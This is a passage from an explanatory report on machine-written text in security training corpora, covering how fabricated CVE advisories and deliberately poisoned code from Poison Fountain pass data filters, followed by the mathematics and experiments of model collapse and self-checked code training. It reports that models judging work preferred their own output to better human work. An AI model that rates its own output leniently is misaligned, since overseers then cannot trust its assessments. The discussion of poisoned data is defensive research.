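MiST also shows why a blanket ban on machine-written text would be a mistake. Machines wrote about 96% of the mid-training text, yet the smaller model's average score on 13 security tests rose from 48.6% to 62.4%. However, the tests are poor at detecting harm from false records, because some use the catalogue's entries as the correct answers. One of the later training experiments also treated those entries as correct, rewarding a model for reproducing the severity data in a CVE record. If the record were fabricated, the model would be rewarded for reproducing false data.

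### Larger collections

Several other security models learned from much more raw text. Ovadia and colleagues cite Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B, both from 2025, as examples of continued pretraining on large security corpora, and RedSage (2026) as a model that combines this with machine-written conversations. For comparison, they added Primus to their own seed documents, which gave them about 2.4 billion tokens. After the same fine-tuning, a model trained on this mixture did worse than MiST on nearly every test.

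A small, selective corpus probably admits fewer false documents, but each one makes up a larger share of the text. A false record of 152 tokens is about one part in 16 million of the 2.4-billion-token mixture. In MiST's mid-training text, a record rewritten at the average rate is about one part in 440,000, a share roughly 35 times as large.

General corpora are larger still, and they select text mostly by rules. FineWeb, which Hugging Face made from Common Crawl, is a widely used example. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software extracts the main text from each page, identifies the language, applies rules about writing quality and removes near-duplicates. Some newer corpora, such as FineWeb-Edu, also use a model to score each page. Code corpora are also checked for licence and structure.

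Zhang and colleagues tested these steps on deliberately faulty code from Poison Fountain. Some people who object to AI companies collecting their work use services like this one to send false text and broken code to crawlers. The researchers examined the code samples by hand and found that 66.5% contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. They then ran the code through the published filters that prepared the training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Even if every rejected sample was defective, at least nine in ten defective samples passed the filters.

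This is the most direct evidence that false technical material survives selection, though the material was deliberate poison rather than ordinary slop. Defects in careless machine-written code may be easier or harder to spot. The same study is somewhat reassuring about web text. A public pipeline kept only 16.4% of the text from crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. But that result depended on formatting rather than content, so a well-formatted false advisory might not be discarded.

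Little of this material had reached the corpora. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and one page in FineWeb. They searched for the output of known tools, so the count doesn't measure false security articles, which no one can trace to a single address.

| Filter | What it measures | A fluent false advisory |
|---|---|---|
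| Language identification | Whether the text is in the wanted language | Passes |
| Rules on form | Length, punctuation, repeated lines, banned words | Usually passes |
| Relevance score | Whether the text is about security | Passes, often with a high score |
| Fluency score | How predictable the wording is | Passes |
| Educational score | Whether the text looks like teaching material | Short record may fail, long article may pass |
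| Deduplication | Overlap with other documents | One copy stays, as do reworded versions |
| Benchmark removal | Overlap with test questions | Passes unless a test quotes it |
| Choice of sources | Who published the text | Fails on an unknown site, passes in a trusted catalogue |

Some filters are meant to measure accuracy. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes one that scored 322 million documents on factual accuracy and other qualities, and kept those above the median on each. Each graphics processor handled about 40 documents a second. At that speed, a small model can notice that a page reads like a conspiracy theory, but it can't download SQLite to check whether a function exists. *Gaperon* (2025), about a set of French and English models, describes a similar classifier whose criteria include factual reliability and the use of credible sources. A fabricated advisory with a CVE number and a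 link to the NVD would seem to meet the criterion for credible sources.

### Do quality filters favour machine-written text?

A filter that admits low-quality synthetic text as readily as other text does not reduce its share of the training data. A filter that selected machine-written text more often than human-written text would make machine-written text more common in the training data than on the web. This is a real possibility because models help make the filters.

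FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large language model score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the content. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from rejected to accepted. The shares were 5% and 7% for two similar classifiers. Few ordinary pages pass, because the average score is so far below the cut-off. The rewritten pages are therefore probably a large addition to those already accepted.

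Some of the problem comes from the large model that supplied the original scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people score 100 pages by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers chose pages where the rewriting had made the most difference, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

The experiment shows that these classifiers give higher scores to a style, but not that they favour machine authorship, because no person rewrote the same pages for comparison. For security text the distinction hardly matters, since chatbots asked for an advisory or an explanation tend to write in tidy, encyclopaedic prose. A more direct route for bias, according to *Gaperon*, is that the developers of DCLM, another public web corpus, included machine-written instruction data among the examples of good text used to train their classifier.

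Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found that standard data selection steps did not generally favor machine text. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, when people wrote nearly all of them, and had 35 models write comments on the same videos. They then joined the comments into longer documents and applied the selection steps, including deduplication and a filter on how predictable the wording was. Human comments were kept at the highest rates, along with machine comments from several models that were each given a different topic or tone. Comments from a single model were kept less often, apparently because they were too alike. Deduplication may therefore remove more slop when many people paste the same request into the same chatbot. But advisories by different human writers also resemble one another, so human text may have less of an advantage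 in security writing.

Bias is better documented when a model judges competing pieces of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so.

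The Epoch result does not transfer directly to web filtering, because a classifier that scores each page on its own has no human version to compare it with, and most web pages weren't written by the model doing the scoring. It applies more closely to MiST, in which one Qwen model both wrote and scored the samples. There is good evidence that filters favour a polished style and that models score their own output leniently, but only weak evidence that web filters favour text because it is machine-written. The main problem for security is that a false advisory can pass a filter that has none of these biases.

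### What security researchers check

Companies seldom publish their selection rules in full, but academic papers have to describe their data. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two people checked each paper for the same nine common mistakes.

Of the 72 papers, 45 trained a model. Ten of those 45 used text that other models had generated, and none of the ten discussed the risk to data quality. Three papers trained on material from the internet without any strategy to verify it, and 17 more probably did the same. None of these 20 discussed the risk of poisoned data.

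Fifteen papers used, or probably used, labels that a model produced and nobody validated, and nine of them discussed this. Researchers seem to think about a model's mistakes when it replaces a human annotator, but they scrutinize text from the web less.

These counts describe missing checks and don't show that any of the 20 web datasets contained slop. Most of the work predates the surge of machine-written security reports, and researchers may have become more careful since.

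### A rejected record and its copies

In a hypothetical case, someone posts a false advisory about a small library for reading audio files on GitHub on Monday and obtains a CVE number for it. The CVE catalogue publishes the record, and the NVD and three other databases copy it. On Tuesday, six websites publish articles about the flaw. Four give the CVE number, and two mention only the library and the function supposedly at fault. A crawler saves all twelve pages on Wednesday, and the catalogue rejects the record on Friday.

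A year later, a developer builds a security corpus from that crawl and checks every CVE record against the current catalogue. The check removes the record and, if the developer is thorough, the copies in the four databases, but the GitHub advisory and the six articles remain. Deduplication doesn't remove the articles because each is worded differently. A relevance filter keeps them, and a quality filter may rate them above the original record because they explain more.

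The developer could go further and delete every page that mentions a rejected number. That would remove the advisory, if it gives the number, and four of the articles, but not the two that omit it. It would also remove any page that explains why the record was false, such as JFrog's analysis of the SQLite records. Those are the pages from which a model could learn that the flaw never existed.

A rejected CVE number can still refer to a real flaw. The separate number for Next.js in the React case was rejected as a duplicate, though the vulnerability was serious. A developer whose script deleted every page with a rejected number would lose accurate articles about it, so the reason for each rejection matters as much as the status.

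### What each remedy costs

Developers can limit training data to security text from trusted sources. For the React flaw, this would have kept React's post and the CERT-EU advisory, but it might have excluded Davidson's website. The loss is worse for obscure software, where one researcher's GitHub page may be the only account of a real flaw. The SQLite case also shows that trust in a publisher is a poor guide when the publisher repeats other people's claims without testing them.

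Another approach is to use only web pages saved before a certain date. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses Common Crawl pages from before 2023, which it expects to contain little machine-written text. Such a snapshot covers the main types of flaw and how they work, but it contains nothing about vulnerabilities found since, so a model trained only on it would not know about the React flaw.

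A short delay excludes much less data. At the 2026 rate of about 257 new CVE records a day, leaving out the most recent 30 days would omit roughly 7,700 records. MITRE rejected the SQLite forgeries well within that time. The delay must also apply to the status check and the articles, because an article saved on the first day stays wrong however long the developer waits. A delay would not remove false records that no one disputes.

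Developers who use rejection lists lose almost no coverage if they remove only the rejected records and read the reasons for rejection. They lose more if they remove every page that cites a rejected number, as the imaginary audio library and the Next.js duplicate show. The lists contain only errors that someone has noticed and reported, so they work best for popular software with active maintainers.

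Provenance labels record where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. They don't reduce coverage, because the developer doesn't have to discard anything in advance. Before releasing any training data, Ovadia and colleagues plan to document its sources, collection dates and transformations, and to provide a way for people to report errors or request removal. They also intend to treat each generated sample as a derivative of its source. This link would let a developer who learns that a CVE record is false delete the textbook chapter, paraphrases and questions generated from it, even if none of them gives the CVE number.

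The label has to exist before the rewriting starts, and it helps only the next training run. Labels also don't connect an independent article to the advisory its writer relied on unless the article links to it.

For most security corpora, it would be sensible to delay adding new records by a month or so, check each record's status and the reasons for it, and label all text with its source. This leaves out about a tenth of a year's new records at any one time, but a deployed model can look those up. Developers could then spend their limited testing time on recent records about neglected software, where anyone able to recognize a false claim is least likely to have seen it.

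## Model collapse from training on recursively generated data

Slop that passes a developer's filters enters a training corpus, and the model trained on that corpus may write some of the next one. Researchers call this cycle recursive training. Two small calculations show how it can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety, even if the original text is accurate and each model learns correctly from its data.

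### A distribution that narrows

Suppose the lengths of security advisories follow a normal distribution. Someone collects *n* advisories and fits a normal distribution to their lengths. They then discard the advisories, draw *n* new lengths from the fitted distribution, fit another normal distribution to those, and so on.

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the sample is most probable. Its estimate of the variance, which measures spread, is the average squared distance of the sample from its own mean:

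σ̂² = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this variance estimate is, on average, 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. After *k* rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* times the original. With *n* = 100, 99% remains after one round, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred. With *n* = 1,000,000, the expected variance takes about 693,000 rounds to halve.

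Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance of each individual chain still goes to zero, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and multiplying by many such factors usually shrinks it. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100, a typical chain has about 36% of its original variance, while a few chains with much higher variance keep the average up. With the biased estimate, a typical chain has about 13%. The bias therefore speeds up collapse but isn't the only cause. This fits the finding in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) that removing the bias from image-generating and similar models slows the loss of diversity.

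The mean also moves by a small random amount each round. These steps get smaller as the variance falls, and the mean eventually settles at a value different from the original. By the end of the chain, all the advisories are close to that length.

Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to *n*. Sampling error alone therefore causes collapse slowly when the corpus is large.

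### A fact that disappears

Now take a fact that accounts for one in every 10,000 statements in a body of text. A random sample of 10,000 statements misses it with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%.

A model that only copies the frequencies in its sample assigns a missing fact a probability of zero, so it never produces the fact and no later model in the chain can learn it. In the other 63% of cases, the fact survives and becomes, on average, about 1.6 times as common as it was.

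Suresh and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a fact has disappeared after *k* rounds. If the fact appears *c* times in the original data, the probability is about *e*^(−*c g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − *e*^(−*g*ₖ). The table applies this formula.

| Copies in the original data | Lost after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
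| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | 14% |

The time it takes to lose a fact is roughly proportional to how often it appeared at the start. The researchers tested a version of this result on simple models that predict each word by counting which words followed the previous few in Wikipedia text, and it held well.

Modern language models can sometimes use the facts in their training data to infer others that were missing from it. A model that has learned how C programs manage memory could probably explain a use-after-free without having seen an explanation of one. But general knowledge doesn't imply which version of a project introduced a particular bug, so a model has to learn that from its training data.

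Sampling settings can also make the loss of rare material worse. Developers seldom let a model choose words with exactly the probabilities it has learned. They often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the choice is between a common statement with probability 99% and a rare one with 1%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the rare one to about 1 in 9,800. If the next model learns that frequency and generates text at the same temperature, the rare statement falls to about 1 in 96 million, however large the training set. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists low temperature among the settings that remove rare material from the next training set.

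### How much security knowledge is rare

General principles of software security are widely documented. Thousands of pages explain what a buffer overflow is and how to prevent one, so even a hundred rounds of the frequency-copying model above would be very unlikely to remove that explanation.

Most of the tens of thousands of flaws that enter the CVE catalogue each year get far less attention than the React flaw did. Other databases often repeat the same paragraph about a flaw, and deduplication is likely to reduce the copies to one. A fact such as "this function in this library mishandles a negative length" may therefore belong in the top row of the table.

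However, models trained largely on human writing are already bad at such facts, as Abdullah and colleagues' test of ChatGPT showed, so recursive training has little of that knowledge to remove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small models trained on the output of larger ones also often fail on rarely mentioned knowledge.

Collapse probably most threatens moderately rare knowledge, which is common enough for today's models to have learned but not common enough to be safe. Examples might be the quirks of an old industrial protocol, an exploitation technique for an unusual processor, or the reasons a project's maintainers treat some alarming behaviour as intended. Stenberg's complaint that AI tools can't tell a bug from a vulnerability partly concerns this last kind. It is hard to say how much security knowledge is in this range, because the studies of collapse use stories,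 encyclopaedia articles, images and simulated numbers.

### The early experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. It appeared in *Nature* in July 2024, after circulating as a preprint for a year, and distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of a distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

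Their theory covers chains in which each model learns only from the previous model's output, as in the two calculations above. They attribute the damage to three kinds of error, which can build on one another. The first comes from finite samples. The second comes from models that are too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters. The third comes from the training procedure, which doesn't find the best possible model even when one exists.

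For the language experiment, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of that text, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The team trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

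They measured the results by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average error per token that pretraining reduces. A perplexity of 34 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. The models fine-tuned on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than 34, so they kept much of the improvement the real text had produced but lost a substantial part of it.

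The text deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with slightly confused architectural history. The ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team suspected that repetition might be causing the collapse, so they penalised repeated phrases, but the later models got worse.

The generated text also changed in two opposite ways. A growing share of it consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, which is the expected narrowing. But a growing number of sequences were so unlikely that the original model would never have produced them, and these were errors passed from one generation to the next. The second effect may matter more for security text because it adds false information, rather than only leaving information out.

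Keeping a random 10% of the original text in each generation left only minor degradation. That run also used ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain some of the improvement, but it was an early sign that a small amount of real data can greatly reduce the damage. The model generated its text by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences and, like a low temperature, removes rare wording faster than plain sampling would.

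Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image models at about the same time, in work they first posted in 2023. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. The team compared three cycles:

- a fully synthetic cycle, in which each model learns only from images that earlier models made
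- a cycle that adds those images to one fixed set of real ones
- a cycle that adds them to new real images every time

"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" tracks the quality of generated images (how realistic they look) and their diversity (how much of the range of real images they cover). When each model trained only on the previous model's output, faint cross-hatching in generated faces became more pronounced with every generation, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. Adding the same real images to the training data each time only delayed the decline. With enough new real images in each generation, neither quality nor diversity declined.

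They also tested biased sampling, the image equivalent of a low temperature. The digits stayed legible, but by the tenth generation the model drew essentially one version of each. The bell curve example shows why variety disappears so quickly. Sampling with only 70% of the fitted variance each round leaves 17% of the original variance after five rounds, while unbiased sampling with 100 samples per round would leave about 95%.

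Both teams showed that collapse happens under the conditions they set. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) describes the fully synthetic cycle as a worst case that isn't typical of real applications, and Alemohammad and colleagues say much the same about their own version. Researchers have since disagreed mainly about which conditions are typical.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

Most early studies held the size of the training set constant, so each generation's text replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that data on the web accumulate instead, and they tested both cases.

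Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each trained model then wrote a new set of the same size, which was used to train the next model. When the new stories replaced the earlier ones, the error on real test stories rose with every generation for every model size, but when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell.

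A larger training set could explain that on its own, so the researchers also replaced the original stories with a growing number of synthetic ones to match its size. The error still rose, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories made the difference.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether a chain stays close to its starting text, not whether that text is human-written or good. If the starting text had contained fabricated advisories, the same procedure would have preserved them too.

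The researchers explain the difference with a linear model, which predicts an output by multiplying each of *d* inputs by a weight and adding the results. Each round uses *T* examples, and the outputs contain random noise with variance σ². The starting error is

*E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each model learns only from the previous model's output, the error after *n* rounds is *E* × *n*, because every round contributes its own noise in full. If the data accumulate, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the examples. Its noise moves the weights by 1/*i* as much, and since the error is squared, it adds only 1/*i*² as much error. The total is

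*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64 times the starting error. When synthetic data replace the originals but grow in number, the terms are 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*², and the sum grows slowly without limit.

The last column of the table below shows the formula's value for *E* when people write every new batch, assuming *T* is much larger than *d*. All values are multiples of the starting error.

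| Rounds | Synthetic data replace old | Synthetic data replace old, growing in number | Synthetic data accumulate | New human data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 | 0 |

Accumulation prevents a runaway decline, but it doesn't make synthetic data a substitute for human data. After ten rounds, the model trained on accumulated synthetic data has about fifteen times the error of one trained on the same amount of human data. Its decline from the first model is modest, so whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on which of those two models is the baseline.

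When synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, a rare fact stays in the corpus, but its share can fall. If no later model reproduces a fact that was one in 10,000 statements, it will be one in 100,000 once the corpus is ten times its original size. A model may then fail to learn it, although a developer who noticed could find the original page and give it more weight.

Results outside language were mixed. For a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, the error stayed roughly constant when data accumulated over eight rounds. For a model of celebrity faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender but seemed to have lost smaller details such as glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated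 quickly even though data accumulated, and they don't know why.

### When more data stop helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this work. They also find that the harm tends to be greater in larger models, up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Their proof is for regression, the prediction of a numerical output, not for language models.

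A simple example shows how such a small share could do this. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an average from *n* measurements with a variance of 1. A share *p* of the measurements comes from a faulty instrument that reads too high by an amount *b*, and nobody knows which ones. The expected squared error is roughly

1/*n* + *p*²*b*².

More measurements shrink the first term toward zero but do not change the second. With *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.1%, the second term is one millionth, and the first falls to that size after about a million measurements. With *p* = 24%, close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages, the second term is 0.058, and the first falls to that size after about 20 measurements.

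Progress does stop at a share of 0.1%, but at a very low error. How much the limit matters depends mostly on *b*, the systematic difference between machine text and the text it stands in for, and also on whether *b* stays the same as the corpus grows, as it does in this example. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' linear model, the machine's own errors shrink when each batch is larger, because the first model then learns more accurately from real data. Their error can therefore go to zero as batches grow, so the two results don't contradict each other.

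It is unclear which assumption is better for text. Models have improved quickly, which suggests that *b* is falling for many subjects. Some differences may persist, such as a polished style or a tendency to rate every bug as critical. Unrelated mistakes by different models would partly cancel, but if many models share a habit, adding more of their text won't average it out.

### What counts as collapse

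Part of this dispute is about words. Each of these teams uses a definition that suits its own experiment or proof.

| Work | What counts as collapse | Real data after the first round | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare cases vanish, then the output stops resembling the original | None, or a random 10% | Wikipedia text, simple distributions |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | The distance from the real data grows | None, a fixed set, or new data each time | Images, simple distributions |
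| Suresh and colleagues | A quantity such as the variance shrinks to zero or to a few possible values | None | Simple distributions, word counts |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The error grows without limit | None, or all the original data | Stories, molecules, faces, linear models |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data no longer reduce the error | A constant share | Regression |

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition. In the linear model with accumulating synthetic data, the error stays bounded, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues say the model avoids collapse. But extra rounds of synthetic data never reduce the error, which is the failure Dohmatob and colleagues call collapse.

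Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four phenomena called "model collapse" in the literature: unlimited growth in error, a narrowing to one or a few kinds of output, a drift towards treating all outputs as equally likely, and the amplification of artefacts such as the cross-hatching. A chain of models can hardly narrow its outputs and drift towards treating them all as equally likely at the same time. A 2025 position paper by Rylan Schaeffer, one of the lead researchers on that study, and colleagues argues that the definitions are incompatible and that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away all human-written data.

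Data accumulation is a good objection to the prediction that models will become useless. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments support it for small language models, since error didn't rise when the original stories stayed in the training data. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that models will lose rare details, because the generated faces in their experiments lost glasses and accessories even when data accumulated.

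Reviews sometimes mix different definitions of collapse. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that collapse is generally considered irreversible. The first claim is true for the error limit described above, but it doesn't mean that models decline progressively. Collapse is irreversible only for someone who no longer has the original data, since anyone else can train a new model on it.

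### Which assumptions fit a web crawl

Companies don't usually replace all the old data when they build general training corpora. Common Crawl still publishes its snapshots from before ChatGPT, and corpora have grown over time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. A developer could come closer to replacement by using only the most recent crawl, which is more tempting in security than in most fields because old advice about software goes out of date. Even then, most pages in a recent crawl are old or written by people.

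People also continue to publish new material, which most resembles the third cycle of Alemohammad and colleagues, the only one that didn't decline. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Bertrand and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning on a fixed set of real data plus synthetic data need not cause collapse if the synthetic share is low enough. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites several studies in which enough human data prevented or weakened collapse.

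Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, work out how much fresh data is enough for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. In their setup, a share α of every training set is new real data and the rest comes from the latest model. If the errors in each round are small, an error made *m* generations ago counts for only (1 − α)^(2*m*) as much as a new one.

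With 76% fresh data and 24% synthetic data (α = 76%), the previous generation's errors count for about 6% and those of the generation before it for 0.3%. If every generation makes errors of the same size, the total settles at about 1.06 times the error of one generation. With only 10% fresh data, it settles at about 5.3 times. These numbers are rough because the formula holds only up to constant factors. Simulations with clustered data points in ten dimensions showed a similar pattern over 20 generations. The clusters stayed stable with 90% fresh data, spread out somewhat with 50%, and dispersed with 10%. Neither the formula nor the simulations are direct evidence about language models.

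The web also differs from the experiments in having many authors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies models that learn from one another, which is more realistic than a single model learning from itself. Different models might make different mistakes and preserve different rare facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on text from only a few synthetic sources produces a more fragile model than training on text from many. The web may fall in between, because a handful of popular chatbots probably write much of its machine-generated text.

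People also supply those chatbots with facts, such as the product, version and symptoms when they ask for an advisory about a bug they have found. Text written this way contains information that the model never had, so it isn't really a sample from the model. The same is true when a tool tests a claim against a real program before anyone publishes it. The closed cycles in the experiments contain no such input, so they better represent chatbot advisories that people requested without supplying any facts.

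Some features of the web make model collapse worse than the theory implies. Chatbots don't sample from their raw probabilities, so the rapid losses from a low temperature are more relevant than the slow losses from chance. People who publish machine text also choose the versions that sound best, which removes more variety. Visokay and colleagues also found the synthetic share rising by about eight percentage points a year. If that continues, the figure of 1.06 would rise, but only to about 1.33 at a synthetic share of 50%.

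Runaway collapse in general language ability looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data. A slower loss of rare content is more plausible, but the evidence on it comes mostly from work on images.

### Losing the rare details first

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, show that counting rare items can hide their loss. In each round, they trained a model on a mix of real pictures and the previous model's output, adding noise to some of the generated pictures. The pictures were small greyscale images of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had pushed pictures of other items into the "bag" category and scattered the real bags away from the centre.

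Something similar could happen in security writing. A later model might produce as many advisories about obscure libraries as an earlier one, with correct formatting and plausible severity scores, but fewer of them might describe actual flaws. Counting advisories by subject would not reveal this decline. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in text, and it used only 128 training examples per round.

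The same study describes a way to forecast such losses without running a long chain of models for every possible mixture of data, which would take too much computation. The researchers trained single generations on different mixtures and calculated the long-run risk from those. On simulated two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by about 3 to 6 percentage points for nine of the ten methods they tried. For the tenth, they were off by 16 points because its behaviour kept changing between rounds.

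*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that diffusion models also lose fine detail first. These models stop removing noise slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable at the end. Each generation therefore learns from slightly blurred data, and the blur builds up even if training is otherwise perfect. With a constant share of fresh data, successive models settle into a fixed, blurred version of the original data. The blur affects fine structure much more than broad features such as the average. The build-up eventually disappears if developers stop a little later in each generation, so that the remaining noise approaches zero. Language models that write one token after another do not generate text by removing noise, so neither this cause nor its remedy applies to them.

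For language, *SynthSentry* (2026) cites theoretical work in which collapse cuts off the rare end of a distribution instead of shrinking everything evenly. It adds that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in language models. If so, average measures such as perplexity are poor warning signals, because common words dominate them. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* cites a study in which training on synthetic text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings from one generation to the next. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated paraphrasing without any training can raise or lower variety, depending on the settings and the starting sentence.

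*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the loss of variety in language models. Each of a model's outputs is converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the embeddings are placed side by side in a matrix *M*. The determinant of *M* times its transpose is large when the embeddings point in many different directions and zero when some direction is missing. For two embeddings of length 1 in two dimensions, it equals the squared sine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they are at right angles and 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart. A steady fall in the determinant across generations would indicate that a model's answers are becoming alike.

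The method needs only a model's outputs, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial chatbot and estimate the overall result from a sample of its outputs. But it measures variety without checking accuracy, so a model that made up a different flaw in every answer would score well.

A test for collapse in security knowledge would need questions with known answers, grouped by how many independent pages in the training corpus contain each answer. Researchers could train several generations of a model, keeping the original corpus in one run and discarding it in another, and compare the scores for facts with one source, ten sources and a hundred. The calculation earlier in this section predicts that the facts with the fewest sources would be lost first. The test would also need questions about flaws that don't exist, because the later models in Shumailov and colleagues' chain began producing text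 that no earlier model would have written.

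## Recursive training with outside checks and with self-checks

In most experiments on model collapse, each model trained on the previous model's unfiltered output. In practice, developers usually filter generated material before training on it, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. The filter can be an outside check, which is a test independent of the model that produced the material, such as compiling or running code. It can also be a self-check, as in the MiST project. Code is useful for comparing the two because running a program can show whether its answer is right.

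### Four code models over five rounds

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran that comparison on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts. The researchers selected 5,000 programs and fine-tuned the model on them for 3,000 steps, and the resulting model wrote the programs for the next round. They tried five ways of selecting:

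- No check: they used whatever the model wrote.
- Compiling: Python's compiler, which rejects invalid syntax, had to accept the program.
- Quality rules: the program needed at least 50 tokens and could not be too repetitive.
- Perplexity self-check: the model wrote 20,000 programs, and the researchers kept the quarter that it found most predictable.
- Good-or-bad self-check: the model again wrote 20,000 programs, and the researchers kept the quarter for which it most strongly preferred the verdict "good" to "bad".

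The table shows the share of problems each model solved before the first round and after the fifth. HumanEval+ has 164 short Python problems, and MBPP+ consists of introductory programming tasks.

| Model and test | Start | No check | Compiling | Quality rules | Perplexity | Good-or-bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
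| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
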